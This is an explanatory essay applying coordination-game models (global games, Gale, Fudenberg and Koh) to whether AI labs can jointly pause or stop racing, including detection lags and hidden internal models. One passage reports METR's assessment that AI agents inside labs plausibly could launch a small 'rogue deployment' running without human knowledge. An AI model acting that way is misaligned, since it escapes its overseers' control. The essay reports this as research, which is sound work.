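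When the model is applied to a leading lab and two followers, a lab that pauses gets θ if all three pause, θ − ½ if only one other does, and θ − 1 if it pauses alone. The leader never pauses if θ is below 0, so when it pauses, the followers learn that θ is above 0. That may not be enough to make them pause, because a follower that believes θ is only 0.1 would still expect to lose by pausing if the other follower raced. But if the followers' own readings of θ are poor enough, they rely on the leader's decision. Knowing only that θ is positive, they expect it to be well above 0, and they pause. All three labs then pause whenever a joint pause is worthwhile.

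With two followers, the payoff formulas put the required error at about 0.17. Below that, pausing and racing are both defensible for some followers after the leader pauses. Followers with good private information are therefore harder to lead, because they can tell when the leader's decision was close. Frontier labs run large testing programmes of their own, so a leading lab would probably have more success with developers that know little about the danger than with its closest rivals.

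### What a leading lab's pause tells its rivals

Neither model quite describes a leading lab, whose interests partly match its rivals' and partly conflict with them. Such a lab could pause for at least three reasons: it has found that its next model is dangerous, it is behind schedule and has nothing to release, or it is trying to get its rivals to slow down. Only the first gives a rival reason to be more afraid of its own next model.

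How strongly a pause suggests danger depends on what else could explain it. In an invented example, rivals think there is a 10% chance that the lab has found a serious danger, a 30% chance that it is behind schedule and a 60% chance of neither. They expect it to announce a pause with probability 90% in the first case, 30% in the second and 5% in the third, where its only motive is to slow the others. After an announcement, rivals put the chance of danger at 43%, the same as the chance that the lab is behind. If they already knew that the lab had a finished model ready to sell, and so was not behind, they would put the chance of danger at 75%.

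A pause is therefore most informative when rivals can see that the lab has something to lose by it. A lab that wants to be believed might thus first show that its model is finished, although this gives rivals a target to match. A pause that looks like an excuse for delay could do harm, because rivals may infer that the supposed leader is level with them. In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, the incentive to race is strongest when labs are level.

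When a lab announces a pause publicly, each rival also has to guess how the others will interpret it. A rival that is privately convinced of the danger may still race if it expects the others to dismiss the announcement as a tactic. Publishing the test results behind the decision would help in a way that private briefings would not, because each rival would see the evidence and know that the others had seen it.

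### After a pause that failed in public

Every lab also learns from a failed pause that θ was above the cutoff the labs were using. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) works out the consequences of such learning for players who can attack a status quo repeatedly and who receive new private information about θ between attempts. The players know whether past attacks succeeded but not how many of them took part.

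After an attempted pause fails, everyone knows that θ is above 0, so no lab would pause if it expected the others not to. The infection argument on the pausing side has to start from a lab that would, so it no longer applies, and giving up for good is always an equilibrium. Whether a further attempt is possible depends on how optimistic the labs were at the start.

In the running example, the labs begin with no view of θ and use a cutoff of 0.3. If their attempt fails, no later attempt is possible at the same cost, however much their private information improves. If the labs instead share a pessimistic initial belief that a pause probably needs every lab (centred on θ = 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5), and their private error is 0.1, their first attempt holds only for θ below 0.20. They learn little from its failure, since they hardly expected it to succeed. A second attempt becomes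 possible once private research has brought the error below about 0.03. At an error of 0.02, it could hold for θ up to 0.28, so a pause that first failed at θ = 0.25 might succeed on the second attempt. The second attempt might also never take place, because giving up remains an equilibrium.

Angeletos and colleagues describe the result as alternating phases of tranquillity, when no attempt is possible, and distress, when an attempt is possible but may not occur. Facts about θ may then predict whether the status quo eventually gives way, but not when or after how many attempts.

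A failed pause can also weaken later policies. Before any attempt, the subsidy that halved the cost of pausing was sure to produce a pause at θ = 0.6. If a government introduces it after an attempt at the old cost has failed, a pause is possible but no longer guaranteed. A cutoff of 0.65 is still an equilibrium, but so is joint racing, since every lab knows that θ is above 0.3 and none would pause without the others. Governments therefore have a reason to lower the cost before labs make a first attempt.

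Angeletos and colleagues assume private signals precise enough to give a unique equilibrium in a game played once, but they still find multiple equilibria when the game is repeated. Unlike another private signal, news of a failure reaches everybody at once and rules out the same values of θ for all of them. Grafenhofer and Kuhle understate this result when they group the model with others in which past moves inform players only about θ and say that precise private signals then leave a single equilibrium.

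Angeletos and colleagues find that when a new public signal arrives in each period, there are always multiple equilibria, whatever the labs believed at the start. After any failed attempt at a pause, sufficiently good news about its prospects makes another attempt possible, though the news has to be better after each failure. A visible change in θ itself could make a new attempt inevitable. For example, if regulators seemed about to impose a pause anyway, some labs might again be willing to pause regardless of what the others do.

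The chance of another attempt also depends on whether labs know how many took part in the failed one. In an extension of the model, players see noisy signals of the size of past attacks. Since fewer labs pause when θ is high, a large turnout suggests that θ was only slightly above the cutoff, which offsets some of the discouragement from the failure. A new attempt can then follow immediately, even if players learn nothing else. Labs would therefore have more reason to try again after a pause that four labs joined and one refused than after one that collapsed before anyone could count its supporters.

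## When a visible pause is hard to reverse

If a lab that pauses cannot restart, and its rivals see it pause, joint racing may no longer be an equilibrium. The lab does not have to guess whether its rivals will join, because its own pause changes their incentives. Of the cases so far, this is the one where seeing rivals' decisions most clearly fails to bring back multiple equilibria. The result depends on there being few labs, on labs learning of each other's decisions quickly, and on each lab trusting its rivals to respond in their own interest.

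### Reasoning back from the last move

Suppose that in the first section's stag hunt, lab A decides first, its decision is final, and B sees it before deciding.

| A's decision | B gets by pausing | B gets by racing | B's reply | A gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 2 | Pause | 3 |
| Race | 0 | 1 | Race | 1 |

A can work out B's reply to each decision, so it pauses. Solving the last move first and then working back is called *backward induction*. B might threaten to race whatever A does, and A would race too if it believed the threat. But once A had paused, carrying out the threat would leave B with 2 instead of 3. To exclude empty threats, game theorists look for a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which every player's plan is a best response from each point the game could reach, even those nobody expects. Joint racing is not subgame perfect because it relies on B's empty threat.

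Real labs have no fixed order of moves. Each can pause today or wait in the hope that a rival will pause first, and if they all wait, no lab pauses.

### More labs and slower reactions

Gale (1995), in *Dynamic Coordination Games*, studied this waiting problem. Each player can make one irreversible investment at any date, and the others can see it. For AI labs, the investment is a pause. The investor pays a fixed cost at once and earns more as more players invest. Waiting does not benefit the group as a whole.

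In the running example, the cost is 0.7 and the benefit is 1, and we assume here that the pause works only if every lab joins. A period is the time a lab takes to see a rival stop and respond, and each period of delay reduces the benefit a little. With two labs, once one has stopped, the other gains 0.3 by joining immediately, so the first lab gets the benefit one period late. If that delay reduces the benefit by 10%, stopping first is worth 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, while racing forever is worth 0. Permanent racing is an equilibrium only if one period's delay reduces the benefit by 30% or more.

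Gale proves that for any fixed number of players, all equilibria approach immediate joint investment as the reaction time shrinks to zero. For any given reaction time, however, delays can grow with the number of players, and with enough players never investing becomes an equilibrium too. Applying the same backward induction to the running example, and leaving out randomized plans, gives these limits:

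| Labs, all of which must pause | Permanent racing is ruled out if each period's delay costs less than |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30% of the benefit |
| 3 | 8.5% |
| 4 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

The limits fall quickly because delays compound. Suppose two labs have yet to stop and each period of delay reduces the value of a payoff by 1%. The lab that stops first loses 0.01 because it makes its sacrifice immediately but gets its benefit of 1 a period late. Waiting to stop together delays only the net gain of 0.3, a loss of 0.003 per period, so both labs may wait three periods for a joint stop. With three labs left, the first to stop could wait four periods for the other two, so it can make sense to hold out for about thirteen periods, and with four left, for more than fifty.

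Even so, making moves visible and final helps a great deal. With only private signals, five labs would join a pause that needed all of them only if the cost to each was below 0.2. With visible, final moves, they join at a cost of 0.7, provided they react fast enough. If the benefit shrinks by 1% a month, five labs need to react within about three weeks, while two labs could take almost three years.

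The labs also have to be few enough for each one's decision to matter. The running example originally had countless tiny labs. Gale notes that such a game keeps many equilibria however fast the players react, because no single player's move leads anyone else to follow. Gale also suggests that if players see moves late or imperfectly, some will falsely announce investments to encourage the others. The others may then wait to see "bricks and mortar", which has the same effect as reacting more slowly.

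### When labs do not know whether a pause can hold

Gale's players know all the payoffs. In Dasgupta's *Coordination and delay in global games* (2007), players again have private, noisy information, and they can postpone an irreversible decision. Those who wait get better information but a lower payoff. In an earlier version, *Coordination, Learning, and Delay* (2001), the better information is a noisy signal of how many players have already acted.

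In the running example, suppose that joining late reduces a lab's payoff by an extra 0.15, and that labs that wait can see almost perfectly how many have stopped. They join only if the pause is going to hold. A lab that thinks this has probability p gets p − 0.7 on average by pausing now and 0.15p by waiting. It therefore pauses now only if p is above 82%, compared with 70% when it could not wait. Fewer labs pause early, but some of the others join after seeing the early pauses.

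The second effect is slightly larger. When the noise is very small, the pause holds if θ is below

1 − c²/((c + k)(1 − k))

where k is the extra cost of joining late. With c = 0.7 and k = 0.15, this raises the cutoff from 0.30 to 0.32. At half that cost of pausing, and with the most favourable k, it rises from 0.65 to 0.73. The improvement disappears if waiting is almost free, because then nobody moves early, and also if waiting is so costly that nobody joins late.

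Dasgupta's players are too small for any one of them to set off a response, so irreversible moves help only by providing information. The model still has a single equilibrium in threshold strategies, though Dasgupta leaves open whether more complicated equilibria exist. Qi (2022), in *Learning and Strategic Delay in a Dynamic Coordination Game*, extends the model to many periods and finds that the option to wait matters only if players learn by waiting. If they all see the same public signal of earlier moves, several equilibria can return, as with the public signals in the previous section.

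### Doubts about whether a rival is watching

A lab may also be unsure whether its rival will notice its pause in time. In the stag hunt above, suppose A moves first and thinks B will see its move with probability q. If B sees A pause, B pauses too and A gets 3. If B does not see the pause, the worst case is that B races and A gets 0. A's expected payoff from pausing is then 3q, while racing gives it 1 under the same pessimistic assumption. So A pauses whenever q is above one third, even if it expects B to race when B does not see the pause.

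Now suppose A knows that B will not see its move, but B believes that A thinks the probability that B will see it is one half. B concludes that A will pause, so B pauses without seeing A's move. If A knows that B reasons this way, A pauses too. Both labs know that B will not see A's move, yet they pause because this is not common knowledge. Similar doubts made both labs race in the electronic mail game, but here the doubts are about what the other lab can see, and they lead both to pause.

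Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2022), in *Rationalizability, Observability, and Common Knowledge*, analyse such doubts for two-player games. They assume that both players are rational, believe each other to be rational, and so on. In coordination games where one equilibrium is best for both players, they find that the players reach it under almost all the beliefs they could have about observability. If it is common knowledge that only one player's move could be observed, they find that the outcome in a wider class of games is the equilibrium that player likes best. In a game like chicken, that player would race and its rival would give way, so the same doubts would not help a pause.

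### A race that grows more dangerous

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) applies backward induction to AI development itself. Two equally matched firms start together, and each improves its technology at a constant speed until it stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the chance of this at any moment depends on the most advanced technology so far. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

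A firm that continues for another moment gains profit but risks a disaster in which it loses everything. If the two firms have equally advanced technology and the rival's stays fixed, continuing is worthwhile as long as the firm's proportional profit growth exceeds the disaster rate. The *ceiling* is the first point at which profit growth no longer exceeds that rate.

One of the paper's examples gives each firm a share of a growing market. When the firms are level, progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8 a year, of which 0.3 comes from a bigger market and 0.5 from taking customers from the rival. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows by a factor of about 1.5 (e^0.4) each year. It reaches 0.8 after 3.5 years, which is the ceiling.

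Before the ceiling, each firm wants to continue whatever its rival does. After it, each wants to stop if its rival stops and to continue if its rival continues. A race can therefore start with racing as the dominant choice and become a stag hunt as the danger grows.

### Why neither firm passes the ceiling

Suppose firm A has already stopped when B reaches the ceiling. B is now the only source of risk, and the extra profit from continuing no longer makes up for that risk. B's best choice is to stop immediately, whatever technology A had when it stopped.

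Suppose both firms reach the ceiling. If A stops, B sees this and, by the argument just given, stops too. A then keeps its current profit with no further risk. If A continues, its best possible outcome is to advance while B's technology stays the same, and beyond the ceiling even that is worse than stopping. B would in fact advance too, which lowers A's profit. A therefore stops, and the technology does not pass the ceiling in any equilibrium.

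A only needs to expect that B will act in its own interest after seeing A stop, so A does not have to trust B's promises or goodwill. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms. The first firm to stop knows that the others will see it stop, the second knows that the remaining firms will see that both have stopped, and so on until the last firm, which stops because that is in its own interest.

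The ceiling is not necessarily safe. In the example, the chance of a disaster within the first 3.5 years is 78%. The firms accept this because they count only their own profits. If each treated the harm to everyone else as equal to its own loss, it would stop after 1.7 years, when the disaster rate reached 0.4. The chance of a disaster by then would be 39%.

### Several equilibria below the ceiling

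The firms' exact stopping times can still vary. Fudenberg and Koh show that the technology always advances at least as far as it would if one firm had the market to itself from the start. In the example, it reaches this floor after 1.9 years. In equilibrium, either both firms stop together at the ceiling, or one stops earlier and the other continues for a while but stops before the ceiling.

The two firms never stop together before the ceiling, because each would rather continue a little longer after the other stops. A firm may still choose to stop first, because its rival then has less to gain from further progress against a less advanced competitor and so stops sooner. In the market example, this happens when customers respond strongly enough to small differences in technology. Either firm could stop first, so there are at least two such equilibria, and each firm would prefer the one in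 which its rival stops first. These equilibria differ in which firm gets ahead and how much risk the firms take, but the firms don't race forever in any of them.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose that when a firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random *detection lag*. News arrives at a constant rate ω (omega), so the average lag is 1/ω, or six months if ω is 2 a year. A firm that hears nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped but the news hasn't arrived. During the lag, the firm that stops first loses ground while the risk of disaster continues.

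Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a race that has reached the ceiling and in which all the rates are constant. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. The disaster rate is λ and the firm discounts future profit at rate r. Profit is currently 1 a year. If both firms race forever, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β, while discounting and the danger reduce its value at rate r + λ. The total value to each firm is

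1/(r + λ − α + β)

If a firm stops first, its profit no longer grows by α but still erodes at rate β. At rate ω, its rival learns that it has stopped and stops too. The firm's profit is then safe at its current level, which is worth 1/r. Stopping first is therefore worth

(1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω)

The critical detection rate makes these two values equal. Multiplying out gives

(1 + ω/r)(r + λ − α + β) = r + λ + β + ω

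Most of the terms cancel, leaving ω(λ − α + β)/r = α, and so

ω = rα/(λ − α + β)

With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, this is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15. (The paper also assumes that r is greater than α − β, which these numbers do not satisfy, but the formula needs only λ to be greater than α.)

If news travels more slowly than this, racing forever is an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh note that there are also equilibria in which both firms stop, so a long enough detection lag brings back multiple equilibria. If news travels faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example.

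A rate of 1/15 a year means an average lag of fifteen years, which is a very easy standard to meet. The firms can tolerate this lag because racing is so dangerous, with disaster arriving after one year on average. A joint stop is worth 10 to each firm and permanent racing only 1.18, so a firm does better by stopping first even if its rival has only a one-in-sixteen chance of finding out before disaster strikes. More impatient firms need faster news. If r were 1 instead of 0.1, the longest tolerable lag would be a year and a half. News of a publicly announced shutdown would travel fast enough in either case.

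### Waiting for the other to stop first

Even with fast news, firms may not stop exactly at the ceiling. Each would rather stop second, because the second to stop gets a slightly better technology and knows that its rival has stopped. This is a *war of attrition*, in which continuing hurts both sides but each hopes the other will give up first.

With an average lag of one week in the example above, going second is worth about 0.14 years of current profit more than going first. But each week in which both firms race costs each of them about the same amount, so it isn't worth holding out for much longer than the lag. If the lag falls, the advantage of going second falls in proportion, and so does the time firms are willing to wait.

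Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this result under what they call a *tail condition*. A rival's progress must reduce a firm's profit by at least some minimum proportion, however advanced the technology, and the disaster rate and the damage from a rival's progress must both stay below some limit. If detection is fast enough, every equilibrium then stops in finite time, and the expected overshoot past the ceiling is of the same order as the average lag. In the constant-rate example, the general theorem applies only when the average lag is below about 20 days, although the exact limit on the lag is fifteen years. The theorem's upper bound on the expected overshoot is about five months for a one-week lag and 15 days for a one-day lag, but actual overshoots could be much smaller.

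### A rival that may never stop

The argument so far assumes that each firm is sure its rival will respond sensibly. Suppose instead that each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. This type could represent a developer that sees no danger, or one that cares only about winning. Let p be the probability that a rival is sensible, and let ℓ = p/(1 − p) be the *odds*. At odds of 0.09, p is about 8%.

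Sensible firms can stop in two ways. One firm can stop first, which is worthwhile if its rival is likely enough to follow to justify the risk of stopping alone. Or both can stop on a date they both expect, but then each is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other stopped. Waiting for proof adds a little risk if the rival is sensible, but it keeps the firm from stopping alone if the rival never stops.

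The next table shows what each plan is worth to a sensible firm, in years of current profit. It uses the same rates as before and odds of 0.09.

| Plan | Average lag 40 months (ω = 0.3) | One year (ω = 1) | Six months (ω = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race forever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Stop on the agreed date | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Continue past that date until there is proof | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
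| Stop first and hope the rival follows | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.20 |

With a 40-month lag, proof that the rival has stopped takes so long to arrive that a firm would rather stop on the agreed date than wait for it. With a one-year lag, waiting is better because proof would come sooner. But if both firms wait, neither stops, and stopping first is still worse than racing, so every equilibrium is a permanent race. With a six-month lag, stopping first is better than racing because a sensible rival follows soon enough.

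Faster detection can therefore make things worse before it helps. At these odds, joint stopping is no longer an equilibrium once the detection rate reaches about 0.43 per year, an average lag of about 28 months. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the rate reaches about 1.79, a lag of under seven months. Between these rates, sensible firms race to disaster, though they could have stopped together if detection were slower.

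For a given detection rate, Fudenberg and Koh divide the odds into zones of low, intermediate and high trust. When trust is low, firms race forever in every equilibrium. When trust is intermediate, immediate joint stopping and permanent racing are both equilibria, so the multiple equilibria return. When trust is high, racing forever with certainty is no longer an equilibrium, and the probability that two sensible firms race forever is at most (ℓ̄/ℓ)², where ℓ is the current odds and ℓ̄ is the lowest odds at which stopping first is worthwhile. The intermediate zone shrinks as detection speeds up, and in this example it disappears when the detection rate reaches about 0.91.

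Even in the high-trust zone, the guarantee can be weak. When the odds that the rival is sensible are 0.09 and the lag is six months, two sensible firms could still race forever with a probability of up to 90%. A one-week lag lowers this limit to 32%, or to 0.3% if the odds are even. The guarantee doesn't protect a firm whose rival is the type that never stops, because the risk then continues whatever the sensible firm does.

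The firms in the example need little trust in each other to stop first. Even with instant detection, a firm will do so only if it thinks there is at least a 5% chance that its rival is sensible. The threshold is this low because racing is so dangerous and the firms are so patient. With a discount rate of 1 instead of 0.1, it would be 23%. The example shows that faster news can backfire, but we can learn little from its numbers about how much trust real labs would need.

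### How well the assumptions fit

Irreversibility is the hardest assumption to defend. Fudenberg and Koh argue that a firm that stops may find it too costly to rebuild its teams and infrastructure. That could be true of a lab that closes its frontier research programme, sells its computing power or cancels the data centres for its next model, but not of one that delays a training run by six weeks. If a lab can restart, its rival has to judge both whether it has paused and whether the pause will last, a problem Fudenberg and Koh leave to later work.

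The model also has two firms with equal technology and profits. The ceiling result holds for any number of firms, but the results on detection lags and trust cover only two. Gale's model suggests that lags would do more damage with five labs, because each lab's reaction adds to the delay the first lab faces. Unequal firms would also have different ceilings, so a leader that stopped at its own ceiling could not count on the laggard to follow at once.

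Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which the disaster rate rises with the number of firms still developing. The ceiling then depends on the rate when only one firm is active, because that is the rate the last firm faces. In the market example, if a single firm produced only half the risk that two do, the ceiling would rise from 3.5 years to 5.2. The extra danger from both firms racing would not make them stop any earlier.

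In another version, the risk stays at its last level after development stops, as it might if the main danger came from models already in use. Stopping only keeps the risk from rising further. A firm compares its profit growth with a ratio, which is the speed at which the disaster rate is rising divided by the sum of the discount rate and the disaster rate. In the market example, this ratio is always below 0.4, while profit growth is 0.8 when the firms are level. There is no longer a ceiling, and perfect observation gives neither firm a reason to stop. An AI pause would probably fall somewhere between the two cases, since halting development prevents accidents with new models but does not remove existing ones.

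Finally, both firms in the model know the disaster rate, whereas lab leaders disagree publicly about the dangers and the pace of progress. Suppose in the market example A has the rate right but B thinks it is half as high. If A stops at its own ceiling of 3.5 years, B sees this and still continues for another eleven months. A puts the chance of disaster in those months at 60%. A's reason for stopping was that B would immediately do the same, so A may now prefer to keep racing, even though it can see everything B does and knows that B is acting sensibly given B's own estimate.

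## When releases are visible but internal development is not

Rivals can see when a lab releases a model, but usually not whether it is training a stronger one or has paused that training. A recent game-theoretic model suggests that when danger is in a middle range, two labs that can slow down and speed up again have two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both hold back. Both equilibria exist even if each lab sees everything the other does, but if internal development stays hidden for long enough, only the racing equilibrium remains.

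### What rivals can see in late 2026

Rivals can learn a lot from a release. They can buy access to the model, test it, read its system card and compare its price with its predecessor's. Large data centres are hard to hide, so a lab can roughly estimate how much computing power a rival has, though not what the rival does with it. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that people often overestimate the computing power behind Anthropic's models. He also said that training most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see inside AI labs today, and proposes reporting, among other things, how they allocate their computing power.

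Labs use their newest models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Sources told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had released, and that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Rivals sometimes see what an unreleased model can do, as when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

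OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently revealed more about their internal development. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's record and noted that labs rarely share such data. Anthropic's charts include unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model is well ahead of the company's strongest released model, as 凤凰网 points out. By the time the charts were published, the August model had been hidden for at least three months.

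A pause in training is harder to see than a new model because it leaves no product behind. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay that the public learned of from Amodei himself. A pause in releases is easy to see but hard to interpret, since a lab that releases nothing for six months may have stopped development or may still be racing with models it keeps to itself. In the earlier example of five labs that watched one another's provisional choices, each lab had to count its pausing rivals to within one, but a lab that sees only releases could easily be wrong about all four.

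### What outsiders have found inside the labs

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has studied work inside the labs that rivals cannot see. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the conclusions, AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, but METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. So a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the lab knows it exists, and a pause that covers only releases would leave this danger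 in place.

Later in the year, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. Adding the internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times and made that argument untenable.

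Anthropic's rivals and the public received METR's conclusions without most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted this evidence on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". A British parliamentary committee asked for the full version, but White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused for the same reason. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

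The redactions matter because a lab's public and private accounts can differ. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

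### A race in which labs can slow down and speed up again

Fudenberg and Koh, whose model of irreversible stopping appears in the previous section, published a second model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026). In it, two labs each choose a development speed between 0 and 1, and can change it at any moment. Safety, which covers alignment research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no risk unless the more advanced lab is ahead of safety, in which case a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both labs' profits.

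*Racing* means developing at speed 1. *Pacing* means developing at speed g, which keeps capability level with safety. As before, a lab's own progress raises its profit at rate α, its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β, and r is the discount rate. Here, though, α and β apply per unit of capability, and β is smaller than α. In the simplest version, the disaster rate is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. If the rate instead rises as capability gets further ahead of safety, the results use the *effective hazard*, the constant rate that would give a joint race from the safety line the same value.

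Suppose the labs start level with each other and with safety. If both pace forever, their profits grow at g(α − β) and no disaster occurs. If both race forever, their profits grow at α − β, but the disaster rate is λ. Per unit of current profit, the two outcomes are worth

joint pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

joint racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Joint pacing is worth more than joint racing if λ is above (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth that both labs give up by pacing. Below that level, either lab can do better by racing, whatever its rival does. A lab that races is always at least as advanced as its rival, so it earns at least as much as in a joint race and faces the same risk.

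A second cutoff determines whether racing can also be an equilibrium. Suppose a lab is slightly ahead, exactly level with safety, and facing a rival that will always race. Pacing for a short time avoids the disaster rate λ but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If λ is above (1 − g)α, the lab slows down even though the rival won't, so permanent racing by both is not an equilibrium. The last column of the table uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

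| Effective hazard | Which plans are equilibria | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

The table compares two plans in which each lab's speed depends only on the current levels of capability and safety. A plan is an equilibrium only if it is a best response from every possible starting point.

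The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the middle region exists because each lab's progress takes profit from the other. Neither lab loses ground if both slow down, but a lab that slows down alone does, and for some levels of danger that loss is enough to make it keep racing.

### Why perfect observation leaves both equilibria

So far, each lab has known the other's capability at every moment, and there are still two equilibria in the middle region. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* helps explain this with an example in which the effective hazard is 0.9, the discount rate is 3, and the other values are as above. One lab's capability is level with safety and 0.1 units ahead of its rival's. That lab slows to a speed of 0.5 while the rival keeps racing, and the rival catches up after 0.2 time units.

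If both labs race after the leader slows down, the leader earns 0.340 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.345 it would have earned by racing throughout. If both pace instead, it earns 0.370. The rival sees the slowdown perfectly in both cases, but it cannot see what the leader will do once they are level, because the leader is free to race again.

When stopping was irreversible, one visible stop could determine the outcome, but here a lab that slows down can speed up again. Stopping development also no longer ends the danger, since systems that are ahead of safety stay dangerous until safety catches up. A lab that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger at all by slowing down, because the rival pushes the frontier forward anyway.

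Since the labs can't bind themselves, they need another reason to keep pacing. In the middle region, a threat works. Both labs pace as long as neither has raced, and if either one races, both race forever after. The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium.

Faster safety research would also help. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the racing equilibrium disappears once g exceeds 0.55. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance from safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing lab.

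### Adding a deployment lag

Now suppose each lab deploys a model a fixed time L after building it. Its rival learns of the model only at deployment, which is also when the model starts to bring profit and danger. A pacing lab that secretly starts to race gains ground at a speed of 1 − g for a time L before its rival can react, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. If its rival races in response, it keeps that lead for as long as the race lasts.

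Below the lower cutoff, joint pacing is not an equilibrium at any lag. In the middle region, it is an equilibrium only if the lag L is no longer than a limit L*, assuming that the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff however far capability gets ahead. Above the upper cutoff, joint pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, because a secret lead would not be worth the danger even if the rival never reacted.

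Joint racing, meanwhile, is a Nash equilibrium at every positive lag and at every level of danger. A lab that slowed down alone would lose profit without making anyone safer. (This test is weaker than the one behind the table of regions, because it ignores situations that the labs never reach. That is why racing passes it even above the upper cutoff.)

A long lag removes pacing as an equilibrium here and leaves racing, which is an equilibrium at any lag. In the model of irreversible stopping, a long detection lag instead added permanent racing as an equilibrium to a game in which firms would otherwise always have stopped.

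### A worked case

When α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so a constant hazard of 0.9 falls in the middle region. Joint pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 and joint racing is worth 1/(2 + 0.9) = 0.345.

A lab that cheats faces a pacing rival for a time L and a racing one afterwards. In the first phase, discounting, danger and the rival's progress outweigh the lab's own growth by 3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.4. In the second phase, the rival advances at speed 1 instead of 0.5, and the figure is 2.9. Adding up the two phases gives the value of cheating:

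B(L) = 1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)e^(−2.4L)

| Lag, in time units | Value of cheating | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |
| Never discovered | 0.417 | 0.400 |

Setting B(L*) equal to 0.4 gives e^(−2.4L*) = 0.232, so L* is 1.461/2.4, or about 0.61. At that lag, the cheat builds a lead of 0.30 units, which, until a disaster occurs, makes its profit 36% higher than in a level race.

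A time unit is how long a racing lab takes to gain one unit of capability. With α = 2, one unit multiplies a lab's profit by e², or about 7.4, if its rival stands still. If gaining one unit takes a year, L* is a little over seven months, and the six weeks for which Anthropic kept Mythos Preview to itself would be well within the limit. If it takes three months, L* is about eight weeks, which is still longer than six weeks but shorter than the three months or more for which Anthropic's August model has stayed hidden.

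These conversions are only illustrations, partly because the labs in the example are very impatient. With r = 3, profit earned one time unit from now is worth 5% of profit today. If r were 1.5, L* would rise to 1.41, because the labs would care more about the future profits that a disaster could end.

The limit is also sensitive to the danger and to the speed of safety research:

| Hazard, with g = 0.5 | L* | | Speed of safety g, with hazard 0.9 | L* |
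|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | | 0.6 | No limit |

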